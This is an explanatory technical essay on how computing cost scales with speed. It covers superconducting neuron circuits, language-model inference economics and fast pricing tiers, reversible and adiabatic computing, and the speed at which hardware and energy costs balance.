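The group later built two of these neurons and connected them to each other. Segall, LeGro and colleagues (2016) report in *Synchronization dynamics on the picosecond timescale in coupled Josephson junction neurons* that the neurons fired about 25 billion times a second, at least 25 million times faster than a living neuron can. Each spike released about 10⁻¹⁷ joules, compared with roughly 10⁻¹¹ joules in a living neuron. The researchers could make the neurons fire together or alternately by changing the strength and delay of the synapses.

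The working circuit had only two neurons with one synapse each. Crotty and colleagues estimated that one chip could hold 10,000 neurons, since manufacturers had already made chips with 20,000 junctions. But each adjustable synapse in the working circuit took two junctions of its own. With 3,880 such synapses per neuron, as in the cortical benchmark, a 20,000-junction chip could hold only two neurons.

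Distance also limits speed. In a circuit that fires 25 billion times a second, light travels only 12 millimetres between spikes, so a brain-sized machine would have to run much more slowly to keep its parts synchronized.

Research on other superconducting neurons is also still limited to single devices. *Pattern recognition with superconducting wirelet neurons* (2026) describes a neuron made from a strip of niobium titanium nitride 20 nanometres thick and 3 micrometres wide. The neuron spikes on its own within a certain range of currents and temperatures, and the experimenters could adjust how often it did so.

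### Sending spikes as light

Jeffrey Shainline's group at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology has a design that trades some speed for more connections. In *Superconducting Optoelectronic Neurons I* (2018), Shainline, Buckley and colleagues argue that neurons should signal with light, because one flash can reach many synapses with very little delay. Each synapse has a superconducting detector that responds to a single photon by adding current to a loop. When the current in the neuron reaches a threshold, an amplifier drives a tiny light-emitting diode, and channels on the chip guide the flash to thousands of other synapses.

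*Circuit designs for superconducting optoelectronic loop neurons* (Shainline, Buckley and colleagues, 2018) calculates that the neurons it describes could fire 20 million times a second, which would make a network 30,000 times faster than the brain. At that rate, light travels 15 metres in a vacuum between spikes, so a network could be far larger than one made of Josephson neurons running at full speed.

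These speeds come from circuit designs and models. *Relating Superconducting Optoelectronic Networks to Classical Neurodynamics* (2024) lists the group's later papers, including work on parts of the neuron such as single-photon synapses and silicon light sources joined to detectors.

Most of the energy would go into making light. The design allows for 10,000 photons per spike from a diode that turns only 0.1% of its energy into light. At about 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules per photon, each spike would take 1.6 × 10⁻¹² joules, 160,000 times as much as a spike in the Josephson circuit. A detector needs 2.1 × 10⁻²⁰ joules to switch, according to *Cryogenic Neuromorphic Hardware* (2022), so a more efficient diode would save far more energy than a better detector.

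### Refrigeration

Both the Josephson circuit and the optoelectronic design operate at 4.2 kelvins, the temperature of liquid helium. Moving one joule of heat from there to a room at 300 kelvins takes at least

(300 − 4.2) / 4.2 ≈ 70 joules

of work. Real refrigerators need several times more, and 1,000 joules is a reasonable cautious assumption. A Josephson spike would then cost 10⁻¹⁴ joules in total, still a thousandth of the figure for a living neuron.

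The optoelectronic design has a smaller energy margin. A network of 86 billion neurons, each firing once per subjective second, would use 0.14 joules per subjective second to make its light. Ideal refrigeration would raise this to about 10 joules, half of what a brain uses, and the cautious assumption about refrigeration would raise it to 140. At 30,000 times the speed of a brain, the machine would draw between 0.3 and 4 megawatts, plus whatever the rest of its circuits needed. Shainline, McCaughan and colleagues calculate in *Superconducting Optoelectronic Neurons IV* (2018) that the heat would be spread thinly enough for standard helium cooling to remove.

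A small machine would waste most of its refrigeration. Segall's two neurons together gave off about half a microwatt, a tiny load for any refrigerator. However little the circuits do, the refrigerator still uses power to remove heat that leaks in from the room. *Superconducting optoelectronic circuits for neuromorphic computing* (2016) treats cooling as a fixed overhead that only a large system can justify. Running a mind faster would spread that overhead over more thought, so up to a point each subjective second would take less energy.

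## Language models sold at several speeds

Some companies sell the same language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots and coding assistants, at more than one speed. In late 2026, a buyer could get text up to 2.5 times faster for twice the standard price, or up to 8 times faster for six times the standard price. Estimates of what thought would cost on analog or superconducting circuits rest on designs and prototypes, because nobody sells such a service.

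### Why text comes one token at a time

A language model writes in tokens, units of about three quarters of an English word. Its weights are the billions of numbers adjusted during training. To produce a token, a computer passes the text so far through the model's layers in order, multiplying by each layer's weights. This gives a probability for every possible next token. The computer picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

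Each token in a language model's answer depends on the tokens before it, so the computer can't finish one token until it has the previous one. A longer answer therefore has more serial depth. The computer can process all the tokens in the user's message together, because they exist from the start.

Every new token also requires the chip to read the weights from memory. Meta's Llama 3 70B has 70 billion weights, which take up 140 gigabytes at 2 bytes each. An H100 chip has only 50 megabytes of cache, so it has to read the weights from separate memory chips for each token, at no more than 3.3 terabytes per second. Those memory chips hold only 80 gigabytes, but if they could hold the whole model, reading it once would take 42 milliseconds. The arithmetic for each token is one multiplication and one addition per weight, and an H100 can do all of it in 0.14 milliseconds. A chip working for one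 user would therefore spend over 99% of its time waiting for data.

### Sharing the weights among users

Once a chip has read some weights, it can apply them to many users' texts before it reads the next ones. This is batching, and the number of texts is the batch size. Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, starts with the time per token on one chip:

token latency = max(*W*/*B*, *bF*/*C*).

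Here *W* is the size of the weights in bytes, *B* is the number of bytes the chip can read per second, *b* is the batch size, *F* is the arithmetic needed per token, and *C* is the arithmetic the chip can do per second. The latency is the larger of the reading time and the arithmetic time, because the chip can read and calculate at the same time.

The two times are equal when

*b* = *WC*/(*BF*),

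which for Llama 3 70B on an H100 is about 300. Up to that point, extra users delay nobody. If the chip rents for $2 an hour, one user alone pays $24 per million tokens, while 300 users sharing the chip pay 8 cents each per million. Beyond 300, arithmetic takes longer than reading, so everyone's tokens arrive later and nobody saves money.

Batching works because all the users share one set of weights. Emulations of different people couldn't share weights because each brain has its own synapse strengths, and even copies of one person would diverge as they learned. This helps explain why the real-time brain emulation on 20,000 H100s had idle time, and so became cheaper per subjective hour when it ran faster. A company that serves a language model can sell its idle time to other users instead.

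Users can't share all of a language model's memory. To avoid repeating work, the computer stores intermediate results for every earlier token in a conversation and reads them back for each new one. For Mistral Large 2, a model with 123 billion weights, these results take up 360 kilobytes per token, or 36 gigabytes after 100,000 tokens. Reading 36 gigabytes for each new token costs about $6 per million new tokens at $2 per chip-hour, and a bigger batch doesn't reduce this because each conversation has its own results. Erdil notes that DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, compresses them to about 60 kilobytes per token, which requires extra arithmetic. Without such compression, a model of this kind gets more expensive to run as the conversation gets longer.

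### Spreading one model over many chips

Batching makes tokens cheap but leaves the latency at 42 milliseconds per token, or 24 tokens per second. To go faster, a provider can split the weights among several chips that read their shares at the same time. With *n* chips, both reading and arithmetic take 1/*n* of the time.

The chips then have to combine their results after nearly every multiplication. A typical layer contains four matrix multiplications that must happen in order. Llama 3 70B has 80 layers, so each token requires 320 exchanges between chips.

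Erdil assumes that the provider cuts each matrix into a square grid with one piece per chip. Each exchange then involves a row or column of √*n* chips, which pass data around a ring twice, in 2(√*n* − 1) hops. A hop takes about 1 microsecond. If *D* is the time for 320 single hops, or 0.32 milliseconds, then

token latency = 2*D*(√*n* − 1) + max(*W*/(*nB*), *bF*/(*nC*)).

More chips shorten the reading but lengthen the communication. At the batch size where reading and arithmetic take equal time, the formula gives these results for Llama 3 70B:

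| Chips | Reading | Communication | Total per token | Tokens per second | Cost per token (one chip = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42.4 ms | 0 | 42.4 ms | 24 | 1 |
| 8 | 5.3 ms | 1.2 ms | 6.5 ms | 154 | 1.2 |
| 26 | 1.6 ms | 2.6 ms | 4.3 ms | 235 | 2.6 |
| 100 | 0.4 ms | 5.8 ms | 6.2 ms | 162 | 15 |
| 400 | 0.1 ms | 12.2 ms | 12.3 ms | 82 | 116 |

The model runs fastest on 26 chips, however much money the provider has. With *n* chips already at work, one more saves about *W*/(*n*²*B*) of reading time and adds about *D*/√*n* of communication. The gain and the loss are equal when

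*n* = (*W*/(*BD*))^(2/3).

*W*/*B* is 42.4 milliseconds and *D* is 0.32 milliseconds, so *W*/(*BD*) is 133, and 133^(2/3) is 26. At several hundred chips a provider would switch from rings to a branching pattern with fewer hops, so the last row of the table overstates the delay. Erdil's more detailed model includes such patterns and still has a best number of chips.

Schöfmann and colleagues' simulated cortex slowed for a similar reason when they went from four Graphcore processors to eight. In both cases, most of the delay comes from how the equipment handles messages, not from the speed of light, so engineers could reduce it. For large models, the shortest possible latency is roughly proportional to *D*^(2/3) × (*W*/*B*)^(1/3). Halving the hop delay, *D*, would cut this latency by 37%, while doubling the memory speed, *B*, would cut it by only about 20%.

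### Why bigger models are slower

The same formula gives Llama 3 8B, which has 8 billion weights, a top speed of 966 tokens per second on 11 H100s. It gives PaLM-540B, a Google model with 540 billion weights, a top speed of 86 on 79 chips. If designers add layers at the usual rate as models grow, the top speed falls roughly with the square root of the number of weights. Erdil checked this rule against tests in which Google ran three sizes of PaLM on its own chips. The best times were 4 milliseconds per token for the 8-billion-weight version, 13 for 62 billion and 32 for 540 billion. Scaling up from the smallest model's time, the rule predicts 11 milliseconds for the middle model and 33 for the largest.

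A model with one weight for each of the human brain's 170 trillion synapses would run about 50 times slower than Llama 3 70B by the square-root rule. That is about 5 tokens per second on H100s, slightly faster than people talk. This is a rough guess, since the model would be more than 300 times larger than the biggest one in those tests. Designers can also avoid much of the slowdown by using a mixture of experts, as many large models do. These models use only a fraction of their weights for each token, and a chip serving a small batch can skip the rest.

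Adding layers to a model slows it down more than widening them does. Chips can split the work of reading a wider layer's extra weights. But doubling the number of layers doubles the number of exchanges the chips must make in sequence, and splitting the work doesn't shorten that sequence.

### Why top speed costs more than the simple model predicts

Under the simple formula, communication takes about twice as long as reading at the best number of chips. Each token therefore takes about three times as long as the reading alone, so the chips do useful work only a third of the time and the cost per token is three times the minimum. For Llama 3 70B, the cost is 2.6 times the minimum because it uses fairly few chips. By this reckoning, a provider could run the model ten times faster than on one chip for less than three times the cost, and would have little reason to offer a slow service.

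Prices vary much more than this in practice. The simple formula includes the delay before a message arrives but leaves out the time needed to transmit the data, which grows with the batch because each user adds data to every exchange. Erdil calculates that a batch of 100 users, with 10,000 numbers to send per user, adds about 16 microseconds to each exchange. Over 320 exchanges, that comes to 5 milliseconds per token, which is more than the simple formula's total of 4.3 milliseconds.

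The provider can reduce this delay by serving fewer users at once, in a smaller batch. Each token then costs more because fewer users share the cost of reading the weights. The simple formula leaves out this tradeoff between speed and price because it keeps the batch size fixed.

Starting each calculation also takes about 4 microseconds, and starting each exchange takes about 6.8. Each token requires 320 of each, so startup adds 3.5 milliseconds per token, not counting the time to move data.

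Erdil's detailed model includes all these delays. In one efficient arrangement, Llama 3 70B runs on 13 chips with a batch of 136 at 83 tokens per second, about a third of the simple formula's top speed. At that speed, a million tokens already costs $0.70, more than six times the minimum of about $0.11 that the arithmetic would cost if the chips never had to wait.

The model fits real services fairly well, although Erdil did not adjust it to match them. The main exception was the fastest provider using Nvidia chips in 2024, which sold Llama 3 70B at about 150 tokens per second for 90 cents per million tokens. That was a better combination of speed and price than the model allowed, even with each weight stored in 1 byte. Erdil concluded that the provider must have found a way to run Llama 3 70B less than once per token.

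### Guessing ahead

Speculative decoding does this with a small model that drafts several tokens in a row. The large model then checks the whole draft in one pass, which takes little longer than producing a single token because the chips still read the large model's weights only once.

For each drafted token, the check compares the probability *p* that the large model assigns to it with the probability *q* that the small model assigned. The computer keeps the token with probability min(1, *p*/*q*). At the first rejection, it discards the rest of the draft and draws a replacement token from corrected probabilities. The correction ensures that the finished text has exactly the same probability distribution as text written by the large model alone.

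If each token has a probability *a* of passing and the small model drafts *g* tokens, one round produces on average

(1 − *a*^*g*)/(1 − *a*)

tokens. Erdil measured pass rates of 0.7 to 0.9 for pairs of Llama models. At 0.8, a draft of five tokens yields 3.4. Take 4.3 milliseconds for a pass of Llama 3 70B and 1 millisecond for each token that Llama 3 8B drafts. A round then takes 9.3 milliseconds, or 2.8 per token, so the text comes about 1.5 times faster. In the detailed model, speculation doubles the speed of the larger Llama 3.1 405B, from 35 tokens per second to 71, and raises its cost per token by only 12%.

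Longer drafts soon stop helping, because an early mistake means discarding everything drafted after it. At a pass rate of 0.8, the average cannot exceed five tokens per round, however long the draft. Speculation saves time on tokens that a smaller model can predict, but the large model still has to generate less predictable text one token at a time.

### Keeping the weights on the chip

The other way to avoid slow memory is to store the weights beside the circuits that use them, as the Graphcore processors do with synapses. The chip company Groq builds processors that read on-chip memory at up to 80 terabytes per second, 24 times the rate of an H100. Each holds only 230 megabytes, so storing Llama 3 70B at 2 bytes per weight would take about 600 of them.

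Groq's chips can read the weights 24 times as fast as Nvidia's, but when Erdil compared the services, Groq's was only two to three times as fast as the fastest one on Nvidia chips. The simple formula predicts a speedup of about 2.9, the cube root of 24. Once the chips can read the weights quickly, communication takes up most of the time.

Cerebras, another chip company, reduces both delays by making each chip as large as a whole silicon wafer. One wafer holds 44 gigabytes of on-chip memory (Er, 2026, *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast*). Each wafer stores some of the model's layers, so every token passes from wafer to wafer. Llama 3 70B would fit on four wafers, so each token would need only three transfers between wafers.

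The top speed at which ordinary chips can run a language model has risen more slowly than their arithmetic speed. For Llama 3 70B at 1 byte per weight, Erdil's detailed model gives a top speed of 105 tokens per second on Nvidia's V100, 132 on its successor, the A100, and 152 on the H100. Over those two generations the top speed rose by less than half, though the number of chips needed to reach it fell from 102 to 24.

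### What companies charge for speed

In February 2026 Anthropic began selling a fast version of Claude Opus 4.6, which produced tokens up to 2.5 times faster than the standard service. The fast version cost $150 per million output tokens, six times the standard price of $25, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new Claude Fast Mode trades your wallet for speed*. Edwards (2026), in *OpenAI sidesteps Nvidia with unusually fast coding model on plate-sized chips*, gives a standard speed of 68.2 tokens per second, which puts the fast version at up to about 170.

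Fast Claude models now cost much less relative to standard ones. According to Anthropic's *Fast mode*, the same model still runs at up to 2.5 times the standard speed. Anthropic charges $80 per million output tokens for Claude Fable 5.2 in fast mode, which is twice the standard price of $40 reported in Willison's *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol* (2026). Fast mode previously cost six times the standard price. The less expensive Claude Opus 5.5 also costs $40 in fast mode, so customers can get either Opus 5.5 at the higher speed or Fable 5.2 at standard speed for the same price.

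OpenAI's *Fast mode* offers GPT-5.6 Sol at up to 2.5 times the speed for twice the price. OpenAI's *Fast mode for API Customers* sets a target of more than 80 tokens per second for this model, to be met 99% of the time. Vercel, a company that routes developers' requests to AI providers, measured a median of 84 tokens per second for the newer GPT-6 Astra in Fast mode.

In August 2026 OpenAI introduced a much faster tier called Ultrafast, which ran GPT-5.6 Sol on Cerebras wafers. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) gives its speed as up to 750 tokens per second and up to 14 times the standard speed, which implies a standard speed of about 54 tokens per second. Only selected customers had access, and OpenAI announced no price.

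Large speedups don't require wafer-scale chips. On 1 October, OpenAI launched Ultrafast for GPT-6 Astra on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, at up to 8 times the standard speed, according to *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast* (Harris, 2026). OpenAI's engineers had used the company's own models to improve the software. If Vercel's figure of 84 tokens per second is 2.5 times Astra's standard speed, Ultrafast would reach about 270, which is still less than 750.

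In late November, OpenAI's rate card, *Flagship models*, listed GPT-6 Astra at $50 per million output tokens in the standard tier, $100 in Fast and $300 in Ultrafast. GPT-6.1 Sol also costs six times as much in Ultrafast as in standard. For the newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, Ultrafast costs three times the standard price until 28 February 2027 and six times after that.

Customers who can wait pay less. OpenAI's Batch tier costs half the standard price. For some models, background requests are 30% cheaper with a two-hour deadline and 40% cheaper with an eight-hour one. Customers get these discounts for accepting a delay rather than slower output, because the provider can hold a job until chips are free and then run it at any speed.

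### How steeply the price rises

Token prices can serve as a measure of cost per subjective second, if each token counts as a fixed amount of the model's thinking. Suppose that

price per token ∝ speedᵏ.

The exponent then follows from the two multiples:

*k* = ln(price multiple) / ln(speed multiple).

If *k* were 0, the price per token would be the same at every speed, and the cost per calendar second would rise in proportion to speed. If *k* is 1, doubling the speed doubles the price per token and quadruples the cost per calendar second. The table uses the companies' maximum speeds.

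| Tier | Speed | Price per token | Bill per calendar second | *k* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 fast mode, February 2026 | 2.5× | 6× | 15× | 1.96 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 fast mode | 2.5× | 2× | 5× | 0.76 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol Fast | 2.5× | 2× | 5× | 0.76 |
| GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast | 8× | 6× | 48× | 0.86 |

The exponent is above 0 in every row, so each faster tier costs more per subjective second. If prices follow costs, these models already run faster than what the economist Robin Hanson calls the top cheap speed, the highest speed at which a mind's cost is still nearly proportional to its speed. The discounts for delayed work suggest that even the standard tier may exceed it, though some of those discounts probably reflect the use of chips that would otherwise sit idle at night.

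The exponent for the first Claude tier was close to 2, which is also the exponent for a processor sped up by raising its voltage, where energy per operation grows with the square of the speed. The resemblance is a coincidence, since a fast language model costs more mainly because each chip serves fewer users at once and spends more of its time communicating with other chips.

No single value of the exponent *k* describes the whole range. In the simple formula for Llama 3 70B, going from 1 chip to 8 makes the model 6.5 times faster with a *k* of only 0.1. From 8 chips to 26, *k* is 1.8, and beyond 26 the model can't run faster at any price. In OpenAI's prices for GPT-6 Astra, *k* also rises, but only slightly, from 0.76 between standard and Fast to 0.94 between Fast and Ultrafast.

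Prices are an imperfect guide to cost, because they include the seller's profit and rise when capacity is short. GPT-6.2's Ultrafast price will double on 1 March 2027. If that tier is also 8 times faster than standard, *k* will rise from 0.53 to 0.86 with no change in the hardware. Anthropic charged half price for Opus 4.6's fast mode until 16 February 2026, which made *k* 1.2 during the offer and 1.96 afterwards. Scarcity clearly mattered too, since OpenAI said it would open the Cerebras service to more customers as capacity grew, and Anthropic limits fast requests separately from standard ones.

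The companies also raise the price of input tokens by the same multiple, though Anthropic says fast mode speeds up output but doesn't shorten the wait before the first token. If a provider's prices closely followed its costs, it would probably raise the output price more and the input price less.

The speeds are maximums, so the exponents are more likely to be too low than too high. If Ultrafast averaged 5 times the standard speed instead of 8, its *k* would be 1.1.

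Erdil estimated a higher exponent by considering how much customers value speed. The calculation assumes that a token's value to customers grows as a power of its speed, and that competition pushes providers to the speed offering the most value per dollar. At that speed, the exponent of value must equal the exponent of price, or a provider could offer more value per dollar by running slightly faster or slower. Prices from 2024 fitted an exponent of about 3, so a further 1% of speed would have raised the cost per token by about 3%.

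Today's tiers have a much lower exponent. This may be because a provider with a single tier had to make it fast enough for impatient customers, while a provider with several can run the standard tier slowly and cheaply, which leaves more room to speed up at moderate cost. Better hardware and software may also have flattened the curve, as the fall in Anthropic's multiple from six to two within the year suggests. Outsiders can't separate these effects from changes in profit margins without knowing the companies' costs.

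### Token rates and human speech

People talk at roughly 150 words per minute, or about 3 tokens per second. By that standard, even the ordinary services are fast:

| Service | Tokens per second | Multiple of human speech |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard | about 54 | 18 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, standard | 68 | 23 |
| GPT-6 Astra, Fast | 84 | 28 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, fast mode | about 170 | 57 |
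| GPT-5.6 Sol, Ultrafast | up to 750 | 250 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark on Cerebras | over 1,000 | over 330 |

At 750 tokens per second, a model could write out a 90,000-word novel in under three minutes. That doesn't mean it thinks 250 times faster than a person, since other measures give very different speedups. Take Llama 3 70B at 235 tokens per second:

- It produces words about 78 times as fast as a person talks.
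- It completes about 75,000 matrix multiplications in a row each second. A brain gets through about 200 successive neural steps, so by this measure the model is nearly 400 times faster.
- It does 3.3 × 10¹³ FLOP per second for each user, about a thirtieth of the 10¹⁵ that Carlsmith thinks is probably enough to match a brain.

The same model on the same chips can therefore be either hundreds of times faster than a brain or 30 times slower. People also think a great deal between words. Many language models reason in writing, so some of their tokens correspond to this silent thought.

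Token rates tell us even less about felt time. Nobody knows whether language models experience anything or, if they do, how many tokens correspond to a moment of experience. The fast and standard tiers run the same model with the same calculations, and the text does not show whether 4 or 40 milliseconds passed between two tokens.

A higher token rate does not shorten every task by the same factor. Some models need fewer tokens than others to do the same job. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra got better results than earlier models in several evaluations with substantially fewer output tokens, and at a lower estimated cost per task despite its higher price per token. Cerebras ran GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast and Claude Fable 5 on the 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. Ultrafast produced tokens 11 times as fast but finished the test only 7 times as fast, taking just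 over 11 hours while Fable 5 took 78.

Running the same model faster speeds up only part of each task. A coding agent still has to run programs, search files and wait for replies from other computers, all of which take as long as before. On GDPval, a set of professional tasks, Er reports that Ultrafast completed whole tasks 5.6 times faster than standard GPT-5.6 Sol. If it wrote tokens the full 14 times faster, Amdahl's law implies that about 12% of the original time went to something other than writing tokens. If that time stayed the same, a model that wrote instantly would finish the tasks less than nine times faster than the standard version.

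## Reversible computers, which save energy by running slowly

The faster tiers of a language model cost more per token mainly because of how chips share memory and pass messages. On a reversible computer, cost would depend on speed for a more basic reason. Such a computer keeps enough information at every step to run its calculation backwards, which lets its circuits return most of their electrical energy to the power supply, but only if they switch gradually. The more slowly a mind ran on such a computer, the less energy it would use per thought.

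### Logic that discards nothing

An AND gate takes two bits and outputs a 1 only if both are 1. If it outputs a 0, the inputs could have been 00, 01 or 10. On random inputs, the gate therefore discards about 1.2 bits of information each time, and the Landauer limit sets a minimum on the heat this releases.

The Toffoli gate does the same job without losing information. It has three input bits and three output bits. The first two pass through unchanged, and the third flips if the first two are both 1. If the third bit starts as 0, it ends as the AND of the other two. Running the gate again restores the original bits.

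Michael Frank (2020), a computer scientist then at Sandia National Laboratories, calls an operation logically reversible if no two starting states lead to the same final state. In practice, this only needs to hold for starting states that can occur. For example, a circuit that writes an answer into a bit is reversible if that bit is certain to be blank beforehand.

### Undoing the working

A computer built from such gates accumulates leftover bits. According to Quanta Magazine's *How Can AI Researchers Save Energy?*, Landauer thought this made the idea unworkable, since a machine that never deleted anything would soon fill its memory. In 1973 Charles Bennett, a younger colleague at IBM, found a solution. The computer runs a calculation forwards, copies the answer into blank memory, and then runs the calculation backwards. This clears the intermediate results, leaving only the input and the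 answer.

Bennett's method takes about twice as long as an ordinary calculation, and it needs enough memory to hold all the working at once. In 1989 Bennett showed that splitting the calculation into stages can reduce the memory needed, though the calculation takes longer. To get through two stages, the computer runs the first, runs the second from the saved result, and then undoes the first. This takes three runs to advance two stages, but it frees the memory that held the intermediate result. The computer can then treat the pair as one longer stage and apply the same method to pairs of pairs.

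For a calculation with 1,024 stages, the options include:

- saving 1,024 intermediate states and taking twice as long
- saving 63 states and taking 3.9 times as long
- saving 11 states and taking 58 times as long

Some calculations avoid these overheads. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Michael Frank, January 22, 2020* (2020), Frank gave the example of simulating a physical system that is itself reversible, which takes hardly any extra memory or time. Other programs have to be tuned so that the energy saved outweighs the extra work. Frank said researchers had studied these overheads very little.

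The extra time would not necessarily slow down a mind that had more hardware. Once one set of circuits has copied out the result of a step, a second set can start the next step from that copy while the first runs backwards.

### Switching gradually

Reversible logic saves little energy on ordinary circuits, which waste far more than the Landauer limit. An ordinary gate with capacitance *C* turns ½*CV*² into heat each time it charges, whatever its resistance, because the circuit applies the full supply voltage *V* suddenly, while the gate is still at zero volts.

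Adiabatic switching replaces the fixed supply with one that rises slowly from zero to *V*, so the circuit's voltage stays close to the supply's all the way up. If the rise takes a time *T*, a charge of *CV* flows at a steady current of *CV*/*T*. In a circuit with resistance *R*, the heat is the current squared times *R* times *T*:

(*CV*/*T*)² × *R* × *T* = (*RC*/*T*) × *CV*².

*RC* is roughly the time the circuit would take to charge from a fixed supply. If *T* is 200 times *RC*, the circuit loses 1% as much energy as an ordinary one. Doubling *T* halves the loss. When the supply's voltage falls, the charge flows back into the supply, which can reuse it in the next cycle.

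In *RENESIS*, Thornton (2026) adds two further losses in real circuits to this formula. One is a fixed loss per cycle, which arises partly because transistors don't switch on until their control voltage passes a threshold. The other is leakage, which grows with *T*. Slowing down therefore saves energy only until the growing leakage cancels the saving, as on ordinary chips. Thornton warns that an energy figure for an adiabatic circuit is meaningless without its speed, because the loss depends so heavily on *T*. Most designs also carry every signal on a pair of wires, which roughly doubles the number of transistors.

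Adiabatic circuits need reversible logic to recover their energy. A circuit can return a bit's charge to the power supply only if it still has the information needed to reverse the step that set the bit. If it erases the bit, it loses the full switching energy, which Thornton puts at about a million times the Landauer limit. Reversible logic is therefore useful long before chips approach that limit.

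A mind would still have to erase something, because it can't keep every past state forever. Suppose an emulation does all its arithmetic reversibly but overwrites each neuron's old voltage, stored as 32 bits, at every 0.1-millisecond step. With 86 billion neurons and 10,000 steps per subjective second, it erases about 2.8 × 10¹⁶ bits in that second. Frank cites industry forecasts that put the energy of one bit in an ordinary circuit at about 0.8 femtojoules in 2033. At that energy per bit, the erasures alone would take 22 joules per subjective second, slightly more than a brain uses in total. A more efficient program could erase much less, since the new voltage and the incoming spikes nearly determine the old voltage.

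### Earley's bound

Earley (2022), in *A Universal Constraint on Computational Rates in Physical Systems*, proved that contact with warm surroundings makes the link between speed and energy loss unavoidable in any technology, not just in charging circuits. For a given machine, the minimum heat per operation is proportional to the rate of computing, so the minimum heat per second is proportional to the rate squared.

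The proof applies to a computer that runs for a long time and exchanges heat with an environment its designers can't control. It assumes the environment quickly loses any trace of what the computer has done to it. Heat pushes the computer into wrong states, and it has to keep correcting these errors to work. Each correction produces entropy, which leaves the machine as heat.

Earley shows that even a simple chemical system can reach this limit. Some molecules represent the steps of a program, and others drive the program forwards or backwards. If 51% of the driving molecules drive it forwards and 49% backwards, the program drifts slowly forwards. Halving this imbalance halves the program's speed and cuts the heat per second to a quarter, so each net forward step releases half as much heat.

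For a mind that needs to think fast, it matters how strongly the computer interacts with its surroundings. If the interaction is weak, very frequent checks can suppress errors through the quantum Zeno effect. A single serial processor could then achieve the same total rate of computation as many parallel ones while producing the same heat. If the interaction is strong, only a machine divided into as many small, slow processors as possible can reach the best rate. Earley expects real machines to interact strongly, because neighbouring processors would heat one another.

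### How good the trade-off could get

Earley's result gives the form of the trade-off but not how little heat a particular technology could produce at a given speed. Two years earlier, Frank had called this the biggest open problem in the field and said that nobody knew of a fundamental limit. In Frank's review of earlier attempts, the physicist Richard Feynman's estimate for machines driven by random molecular motion was a loss per step of

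*kT* × (shortest possible time per step / actual time per step).

By this formula, a machine running at a thousandth of its top speed would lose a thousandth of *kT* per step. Feynman expected exceptions, and Frank did not regard the estimate as final.

Frank also pointed to calculations by Pidaparthi and Lent in 2018, in which the energy loss fell exponentially as switching slowed down. If real machines behaved like that, slowing them slightly would save a great deal of energy. Earley notes that their system was isolated, and that contact with an environment brings back the ordinary proportional rule. Another line of theory, known as shortcuts to adiabaticity, predicts no loss at any speed if a finely tuned extra force guides the system. Frank asked whether that would still hold once the equipment producing the force was included.

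Momentum computing tries to get around the trade-off by running fast. Ray and Crutchfield (2022), in *Gigahertz Sub-Landauer Momentum Computing*, designed a device that turns a 0 into a 1 and a 1 into a 0. The bit is like a ball resting in one of two hollows. The controller replaces both hollows with a single bowl, so a ball that started on the left rolls to the right, and vice versa. Halfway across, balls from either side pass through the same place, but their directions of motion still show where they started. After half an oscillation, the controller restores the hollows and gets back nearly all the energy it put in.

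The swap has to finish before heat from the surroundings disturbs the motion. In the proposed superconducting circuit, an oscillation takes about a thousand cycles to die away, which leaves plenty of time. In Ray and Crutchfield's simulations, each swap used less energy than the Landauer limit for erasing a bit at the same temperature. Three such devices coupled together could form a gate from which any reversible computer can be built.

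This is consistent with Earley's proof, which covers machines that correct their errors over long runs, because the simulations covered only a single device. The circuit is also slow compared with ordinary chips. Scientific American's *‘Momentum Computing’ Pushes Technology’s Thermodynamic Limits* reports that each swap takes under 15 nanoseconds, and a 3 GHz processor goes through 45 cycles in that time. The circuit also needs liquid helium. At 4.2 kelvins the Landauer limit is about 70 times lower than at room temperature, but even ideal refrigeration would use about as much energy as the lower limit saves. Crutchfield predicted in 2022 that full microprocessors would appear within the decade and could eventually be a thousand times more efficient than ordinary ones. Frank thought the approach was still a long way from practical use.

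A slower superconducting design is more developed. A group at Yokohama National University has made working chips with a reversible logic gate. To compare fast and slow circuits fairly, Frank multiplied the energy each operation loses by the time it takes. In simulations, this product was less than a thousandth of the best value forecast for ordinary chips. It stayed lower even after Frank multiplied the energy by a thousand to allow for cooling.

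### The cheapest speed

Slow operation saves energy but wastes hardware, since a processor that runs at half speed does half as much work for the same purchase price. Hanson (2013), in *A Future Of Pipes*, calculated the speed at which the two costs balance. Suppose that an owner has *N* processors running at speed *s*, so that they do *Ns* operations per second. The hardware costs *pN* per second, where *p* is the price of having one processor for a second. Energy per operation is proportional to speed, so energy per second is proportional to *s*², and the bill for energy and cooling is *qNs*². Dividing the total by the number of operations gives a cost per operation of

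*p*/*s* + *qs*.

The first term falls as the processors speed up and the second rises. Their sum is lowest when they are equal, at

*s* = √(*p*/*q*),

where each operation costs 2√(*pq*). At this speed half the budget goes on hardware and half on energy and cooling.

By the same formula, an operation at *k* times the cheapest speed costs (*k* + 1/*k*)/2 times the minimum.

| Speed (cheapest = 1) | Cost per operation (minimum = 1) | Share spent on energy and cooling |
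|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.05 | 1% |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 20% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 1.25 | 80% |
| 10 | 5.05 | 99% |
| 100 | 50 | 99.99% |

If a mind needs the same number of operations for each second of its own time, the second column also gives its relative cost per subjective second. Running at twice the cheapest speed raises that cost by only a quarter. Running at ten times the cheapest speed costs about five times as much per subjective second and 50 times as much per calendar second. Running at a tenth of the cheapest speed also costs about five times as much per subjective second, because the cost of the hardware is spread over fewer operations.

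On conventional chips, energy per operation doesn't rise until a faster clock needs a higher voltage, and then it rises with the square of the speed. On reversible chips, it starts rising at much lower speeds, but only in proportion to speed.

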